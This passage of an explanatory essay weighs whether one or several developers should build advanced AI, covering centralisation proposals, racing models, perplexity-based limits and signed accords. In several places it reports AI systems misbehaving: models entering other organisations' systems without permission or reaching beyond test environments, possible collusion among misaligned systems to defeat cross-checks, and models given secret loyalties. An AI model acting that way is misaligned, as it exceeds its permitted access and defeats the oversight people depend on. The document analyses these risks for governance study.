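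The effect on security could also go either way. A single project has fewer systems to defend and would probably get the government's best protection, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could also protect several companies. A merged project might have more weak points if it grew large enough. For example, three companies with 100 employees each have 300 people who could leak secrets, while one large project trying to beat China might have 1,000.

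Davidson and Hadshar oppose centralisation because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and it would not need to sell its best models to stay competitive. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project more easily than five. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power, perhaps by giving the models secret loyalties (hidden biases in that group's favour). The government could require the project to share its models and could limit the project's legal powers, but a later government, or the project itself once it was powerful enough, could ignore those rules.

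Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many people in the field give. Someone with a higher estimate might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing, but would first have to show that centralisation reduces racing with China.

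They also deny that centralisation is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, they argue, two projects can split the revenue and each cover its costs. If competition lowers prices, though, twice the training cost isn't enough. In the Cournot model described earlier, two developers survive only if customers spend at least four times the fixed cost. AGI could easily be worth that much, so their conclusion may still be right.

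### What readers objected to

One reader of the post compares building AGI to drawing balls from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. A single bad draw could be catastrophic, because attacking humanity is easier than defending it, so the world should draw as few times as possible. If each of n projects has an independent 5% chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one does is

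1 − 0.95^n.

That is 5% for one project, 14% for three and 37% for nine. In August, nine developers were within seven months of the leader.

Davidson replies that one good project might save the others, by sharing a method of alignment or by proving that standard training is dangerous. The reader doubts that companies would give competitors such valuable research. The formula also overstates the risk from extra projects if they all use similar methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together. Even after an American merger, the world would still have five projects, with a combined 23% chance of disaster. The urn argument is therefore a better case for a worldwide project or halt than for a Western project.

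Similar arithmetic applies to theft. Suppose a spy has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, but only a 33% chance at each of three companies. The chance of at least one theft across the three companies is 70%. Each company's risk would have to fall to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project. A counterargument is that security only has to be good enough, and the US government could probably protect two to five projects to a high standard.

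Another reader thinks the post should compare projects at the same capability instead of the same date. The reader argues that a single project with more resources would reach a dangerous capability sooner, but its model would then be no more worth stealing than an equally capable company model, and would be better defended. Davidson and Hadshar answer that China would still try harder to steal it, because a government project would show that the United States was fully committed.

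They also accept the objection that one project is easier to stop than several. Davidson has become more worried about racing since writing the post, and now thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six. Two is closer to the size of today's leading group than to a monopoly.

Davidson and Hadshar think that whether there is one project or several matters less than how well the arrangement is designed. Better security and ways of preventing secret loyalties would help in both cases. If there were one project, the government could restrict it to pretraining and safety testing, and require it to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. If there were several, they could be required to get a central body's approval for any training run likely to produce a much more capable model.

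### A US National Project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a more aggressive national project, in which the US government takes control of American AI development, restricts other countries' access to the technology and races to build superintelligence. The government then uses the resulting military advantage to stop rival projects. MIRI's researchers describe the scenario because they think the government may well choose it, but they consider it far too dangerous.

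*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven ways for the project to fail:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
- Rivals respond with sabotage or war.
- Progress stalls for lack of computing power or better methods.
- The AI is misaligned.
- Superintelligence doesn't provide a decisive advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence still works.
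- Leaders abuse their power, or can't get political support for using it.

To succeed, the project has to avoid all seven failures. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, and the failures were independent, it would succeed 21% of the time (0.8^7). This figure is only illustrative, because the failures are not independent and a longer lead would reduce several of the risks at once.

Money might be an obstacle too. The agenda notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. In a $30 trillion economy, that is $150 billion a year, just over a fifth of what the hyperscalers were investing in 2026. A government that spent this much couldn't outbuild private companies and would need to use their chips. It would also have to rely on their security, which Anthropic recently judged too weak for its next model.

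The agenda compares four scenarios. In "Light-Touch", companies continue much as they do now. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back AI progress by threatening to attack one another's projects. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, then use it. Lock-in means that a harmful state of affairs, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

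| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

These ratings are judgements that rest on MIRI's view that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control. The researchers admit that their preferred halt would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. They also see one advantage in a national project. If its leaders realised the danger, they could stop American development without persuading several companies, although they might have to give up their own power to do it.

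### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a single project that no country would fully control. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would ban other frontier training on their territory. Non-members that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the profits and cheap access to some models. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

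The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle routine questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, as could any four other founders together.

Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and it would take six founders together to unlock them. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse to let allies switch off its data centres, and suggests the alternative of letting each founder destroy only the chips it owns.

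The project would get its lead by using 3 to 10 times as much compute for its training runs as anyone otherwise would. By the lag formula, this would put it 6 to 13 months ahead if outsiders don't respond. AGI would arrive sooner, but Forethought accepts this in return for the ability to pause later, when AI researchers could do much of the safety work. Paying for the compute would be difficult, since Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without the increase.

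Control of chips is the proposal's best feature. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. But Taiwan, home of TSMC, would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes leaving it out will make China more willing to join.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would need permission to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. By one estimate, Anthropic has already passed that level with Mythos 5. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the rate used earlier, a tenth as much compute would be enough to train an equally capable model after 27 months. The draft lets the project change the threshold, and the project would have to keep lowering it to cover such models.

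The model for this is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. It kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, until regional systems and then fibre-optic cables took business from it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

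Intelsat shows that allies can accept a project in which one country has most of the power, and that they can gain influence later. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40%. Intelsat is weaker evidence that an AI monopoly would last, because it faced little competition. European governments considered a rival satellite system but lacked the technology, and the Soviet system stayed small, whereas China's AI developers are only months behind the leaders.

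Forethought lists bureaucracy, leaks and abuse of power among the drawbacks of an international project. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, because they now think that a software explosion may be fairly mild and that companies may solve alignment for commercial reasons.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a smaller plan that fits the measured leads better. When AI reached certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. The American lead over China is long enough for a one-month pause, but the government would have to pause all American companies together because their leads over each other are too short.

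### Whether a company could overpower states

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that a company with a lead of a few months could become more powerful than a state if AI speeds up its own development. The company's AI might be the only system able to defend against attacks by that same AI. Police and armed forces would then depend on the company, which could train the AI to obey its chief executive instead of the government. Or the company could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons.

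The weapons are the less plausible part. A company would have to build them before it could threaten an army with them, and its data centres are easy to find and need a grid connection. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post points out that the US government could use emergency powers or send an official to ask what was going on. The company would also need far more of the world's resources than any developer has now.

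Dependence is harder to rule out, because the company wouldn't have to fight anyone. Officials would keep buying the best system available, and might notice too late that they could no longer check it. A government with two or three comparable suppliers could use one company's AI to inspect another's. This protection might fail if similarly trained systems were all misaligned and cooperated with each other, which Cotra considers possible.

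Cotra notes that keeping several companies level would be hard to arrange and would leave each with less time for safety. Cotra suggests instead requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking both. The first rule would stop a company from pulling ahead in secret, but it would also prevent a company from using a model for safety research if the model was too dangerous to sell.

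### One developer without a plan

A single developer could also emerge without anyone choosing it, if an investment bust ruined the other leading companies or automated research put one company too far ahead for the others to catch up. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest that the first project to build AGI might change little, because competitors would soon catch up. But if AGI accelerated progress enough, that project could become a world government in practice.

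The international proposal at least has voting rules and divided control of the weights, whereas a company that became the only developer by accident would be governed like an ordinary business. At Anthropic, the special share that protects the founders from a takeover would leave very few people in charge of decisions affecting everyone. No rival could expose their mistakes or offer customers an alternative, and the government would have to design new controls in a hurry while already relying on the company.

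Governments could prepare rules that take effect only if one company pulls far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the growth rate used earlier, a tenfold gap is about 13 months of progress. Today's leaders would lose little under the rule, because their main rivals are already closer than that, but it would limit a runaway lead. It would also mean that more companies held weights that thieves might steal. To enforce it, the government would need to know how much compute went into models that the leader hadn't released.

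## Strategies that rely on several developers

Three companies share the lead and none is pulling far ahead, so many plans try to get several developers to act safely. The developers could agree on limits, obey the same laws, compete to be the most careful or expose one another's failures. Governments could also sign treaties that bind the developers in their countries. The number of developers affects each plan differently.

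| Plan | What it needs | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed safety limits | Every developer near the frontier stops at the same point | Harder, because any one of them can break the agreement |
| Common regulation | Governments enforce the same rules on all of them | More companies to inspect, though the law also covers unwilling ones |
| Competition on safety | Customers and staff prefer careful developers | Needs at least two, but fiercer competition leaves less money for safety |
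| Mutual checks | Rivals test one another's models and publicise failures | Easier, because more people can spot a problem |
| Treaties | Governments agree and can verify compliance | Depends mainly on the number of countries, currently two |

### The arithmetic of agreement

A group of n developers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three developers form 3 pairs and ten form 45. If each developer keeps an agreement with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all of them keep it with probability 0.9^n. The last column of the table covers mutual checks, on the assumption that one developer's model has a dangerous fault and each rival has a 50% chance of finding it.

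| Developers | Pairs | All keep the agreement | At least one rival finds the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 81% | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 15 | 53% | 97% |
| 9 | 36 | 39% | over 99% |
| 10 | 45 | 35% | over 99% |

Three developers are in the December leading group, six are within six months of the leader, and nine are within seven months. With more developers, agreements get weaker but mutual checks get stronger.

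An outside inspector makes large groups easier to manage. Ten developers that inspect one another need 45 access arrangements, but only ten if they all admit the same inspector. Penalties also help by making each developer more likely to comply. For a 90% chance that nine developers all comply, each must have a nearly 99% chance of complying.

The weakest assumption here is that developers act independently. They watch one another, and if one breaks an agreement, the rest have less reason to keep it. A group of nine might cooperate for years and then stop within weeks. Checks aren't independent either, because rivals that use similar tests will miss the same faults.

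Developers have tried mutual checks on a small scale. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Such tests don't cover the models that a company keeps to itself, which may be the most dangerous.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

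A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

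s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as n rises because a team that seldom wins loses little by making its own victory more dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the top team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with e = 0.5 and μ = 4. At μ = 4, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as a capability gain equal to a quarter of the largest possible difference between teams.

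| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 6 teams | 9 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Their own capability | 5% | 3% | 6% | 28% |
| Everyone's capability | 12% | 17% | 31% | 41% |

Adding teams never reduces the risk in the top and bottom rows, but it can in the middle row, where teams know only their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, comparing two teams with five. Weak teams take most of the risks in this case, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. But each team also chooses less safety as the field grows, and by nine teams this effect far outweighs the benefit. If shortcuts matter more (μ = 1), the benefit disappears, and the risk in the middle row rises steadily from 56% for two teams to 82% for nine.

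Enmity (e) matters about as much as the number of teams. If there are three teams and each knows every team's capability, the risk falls from 32% at e = 1 to 17% at e = 0.5. Three teams at e = 1 are about as dangerous as six at e = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on aims or merging teams.

Their most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Public rankings put today's developers close to the bottom row of the table, though unreleased models move them towards the middle row. But their model doesn't cover what happens when teams can see one another's precautions. If an inspector confirms that a rival is being careful, a developer has one less reason to cut corners, and developers could share that information without revealing how capable their next model is.

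### What changes when the assumptions change

The model has one finishing line and one winner, but first place changed hands twice in autumn 2026 and the losers kept competing. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) instead models a race over many rounds in which developers copy strategies that have worked for others. When the race can be won quickly, developers that ignore safety tend to win, and society may need regulation to stop them. When winning takes a long time, society does better under some conditions by encouraging some risk-taking. The results were similar for two developers and for several, so the number of developers matters less in this model than how soon one can win.

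A legal minimum would also limit risk in the original model. If regulators could make every team choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk of disaster could never exceed 20%, whether there were two teams or nine. This is the best theoretical argument for common regulation over voluntary restraint, but it assumes regulators can measure safety, which is much harder than counting chips.

Competition on safety can also change the incentives by making precautions help a team win. Amodei's hope that recruits will help spread Anthropic's practices depends on this. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that candidates might praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much the practice helps recruitment. Customers will also pay more readily for reliability, which they can see, than for a lower risk of a disaster that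 would mostly hurt other people.

### A limit measured by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the most specific agreement to come from a leading developer that year. Developers would promise not to pass a shared limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

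The limit would use perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss that OpenAI has published. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

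Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They complain that OpenAI often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that a pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

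Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but thought a limit based on loss had three drawbacks.

**It misses reinforcement learning.** Training after pretraining can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. The table uses figures from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

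| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

**The loss is easy to game.** According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan warns that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stays just as capable, which would cost almost nothing.

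**It could encourage riskier training.** Developers that can't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning doesn't show up in perplexity and that developers' figures are hard to compare because each developer uses different data. He also proposed combining perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up research. A developer would find it harder to game all these measurements at once, but rivals would also have more tests to agree on.

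A limit on training compute has its own problems. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to thezvi, one METR employee, speaking personally, considered perplexity a better basis for limits than compute because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

Verification is the larger gap. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check. Evaluators inside each company could test its models on text the developers had never seen, and look for training changes whose only effect was to worsen the loss. Without these evaluators, each company would have to rely on its rivals' figures for their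 own models.

### Who has signed what

By early December 2026 neither Pachocki's limit nor any other common capability limit was in force. Developers and governments had made three looser commitments.

| | White House accord, 29 September | Paris Call, 9 November | US–China talks, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; six countries, including France and Canada | The US and Chinese governments |
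| Missing | Chinese developers | Google, Meta, the US and China | The developers |
| Content | Internal controls and outside audits | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | Talk of "joint guardrails" |
| Binding | No | No deadlines or common risk limits | No detailed public agreement |

The White House accord covers every developer in the leading group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the accord. But Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

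The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a wider range of signatories but covers less of the frontier. The Next Web reported in November that Google had not signed, so even if every signatory kept its promise, the call would cover only two of the three leading developers.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details, while China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. In September, the two countries had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. These could help in a crisis,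 but neither limits what a company may train.

Companies that want to go further on their own face competition law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) lists precautions they can take. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

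The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that rules agreed by the leading developers would protect them from newcomers, who can't afford to comply. This concern applies more to expensive paperwork than to a limit on capabilities. The article also questions whether outside evaluators are independent, since Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. That concern is harder to answer as long as companies choose and pay their own evaluators, but a government could instead collect a fee from every developer and appoint the evaluators itself.

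A law would also bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement. Amodei's proposals for such a law include letting the government block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Either law could cover all five American developers, but it would not cover the Chinese ones.

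### Fast followers outside the agreement

If the leaders slow down and the followers don't, the followers should eventually overtake them. Suppose the leaders halve their pace for a year. A follower that starts seven months behind and keeps its usual pace gains six months, so it ends the year one month behind.

But followers learn from the leaders' work, and would have less of it to learn from. If half of the follower's progress depends on the leaders' recent work, its pace drops by a quarter. It then gains only three months on them and ends the year four months behind.

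ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues in detail that this dependence is large. It cites an estimate from the think tank IFP that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them 13 months ahead. Copying the American models' outputs closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk adds other advantages of coming second, such as buying training data months later at a fraction of the price, and concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they had no American work to follow.

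The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on its form. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to shrink American companies' lead, but probably not eliminate it. If the companies keep developing at full speed but delay releasing their models, followers lose access to new models and the true gap may grow. On this view, the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

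The evidence about copying is thin, and the leaders can't fully control copying. Anthropic says early results suggest its new safeguards have reduced the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But when a customer uses Claude for programming, the model's edits and test runs remain visible, and a rival can train on them. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied agentic coding more than any other skill, and it is the most useful one for automating AI research.

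Even if the leaders keep their lead, an agreement among them delays a dangerous capability only until a follower outside the agreement develops it. If that takes nine months, governments have nine months to prepare their defences or persuade the follower to join. Nine months could be long enough to fix the worst faults in widely used software, but probably not to solve alignment.

A successful limit would also become harder to maintain over time, because other developers would catch up with those that had stopped, and each would have to decide whether to stop too. In the earlier arithmetic, going from three developers to nine reduces the chance of full compliance from 73% to 39%. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever cited falling costs and the growing number of developers as reasons why stopping superintelligence might require something like global surveillance.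 An agreement among the leading developers is best understood as a way to gain time for a broader one.

American politics may prevent even that. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian expects the demand to "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation. Efforts to widen the lead can also make a treaty less likely, because they strengthen China's suspicion that calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) also reports this suspicion.

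### Protection from power, or more chances of failure

The best reason to want several developers, despite these problems, is that a single developer would have too much power. OpenAI argues that competition gives people a choice and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. Customers and governments can leave a company that abuses its position if another company's model is nearly as good. Rivals also have a commercial reason to publicise misconduct, which adds to Davidson and Hadshar's case against a single Western project.

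The reply is the earlier urn argument, that every extra developer adds another chance of a serious failure. Three of the five American developers have already had smaller failures of a similar kind. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These incidents support the worry that more developers mean more failures, but their similarity also suggests that they share causes.

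A simple calculation can combine the two arguments. Suppose, as in the urn example, that each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, and that a lone developer has a 20% chance of seizing power, which halves with each additional rival.

| Developers | Disaster | Seizure of power | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% | 19% |
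| 6 | 26% | 0.6% | 27% |
| 9 | 37% | 0.1% | 37% |

In this example, where each developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, two or three developers are safest. If that chance is 1%, five are safest. The inputs are invented, but many others give the same pattern. The first one or two rivals provide most of the protection against a seizure of power, while each further developer adds nearly as much risk of disaster as the one before. So people who disagree about the best number of developers may be disagreeing about how likely each one is to cause a disaster.

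The halving assumption could be too generous, because a few companies can be powerful together. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios that vary in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. In the scenario called Big AI, a handful of American companies control chips, cloud services and distribution. In one ending, their AI agents drive growth but leave workers behind. In the other, "Silicon Blackmail", the companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

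Plateau, the decentralised scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), also has two endings. They depend on one enormous training run at an imaginary company, FrontierAI. If the run disappoints, investors leave, progress slows, and cheap open models spread without causing a catastrophe. If it succeeds, rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later an open-weight developer releases a model that is just as good. Volunteers remove its safeguards by December 2027, and criminals use it for automated hacking that overwhelms small companies and local governments.

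Both endings begin with the same spread of developers but differ in whether the technology is dangerous by the time it spreads, so the number of developers alone doesn't determine the outcome. The peaceful ending depends on AI progress stalling for lack of data and money, and by late 2026 it had not stalled for either reason. The four-month delay, however, is close to the lag of real open-weight models on the ECI.

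In the violent ending, the United States, the EU and China respond by banning the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been below that threshold.
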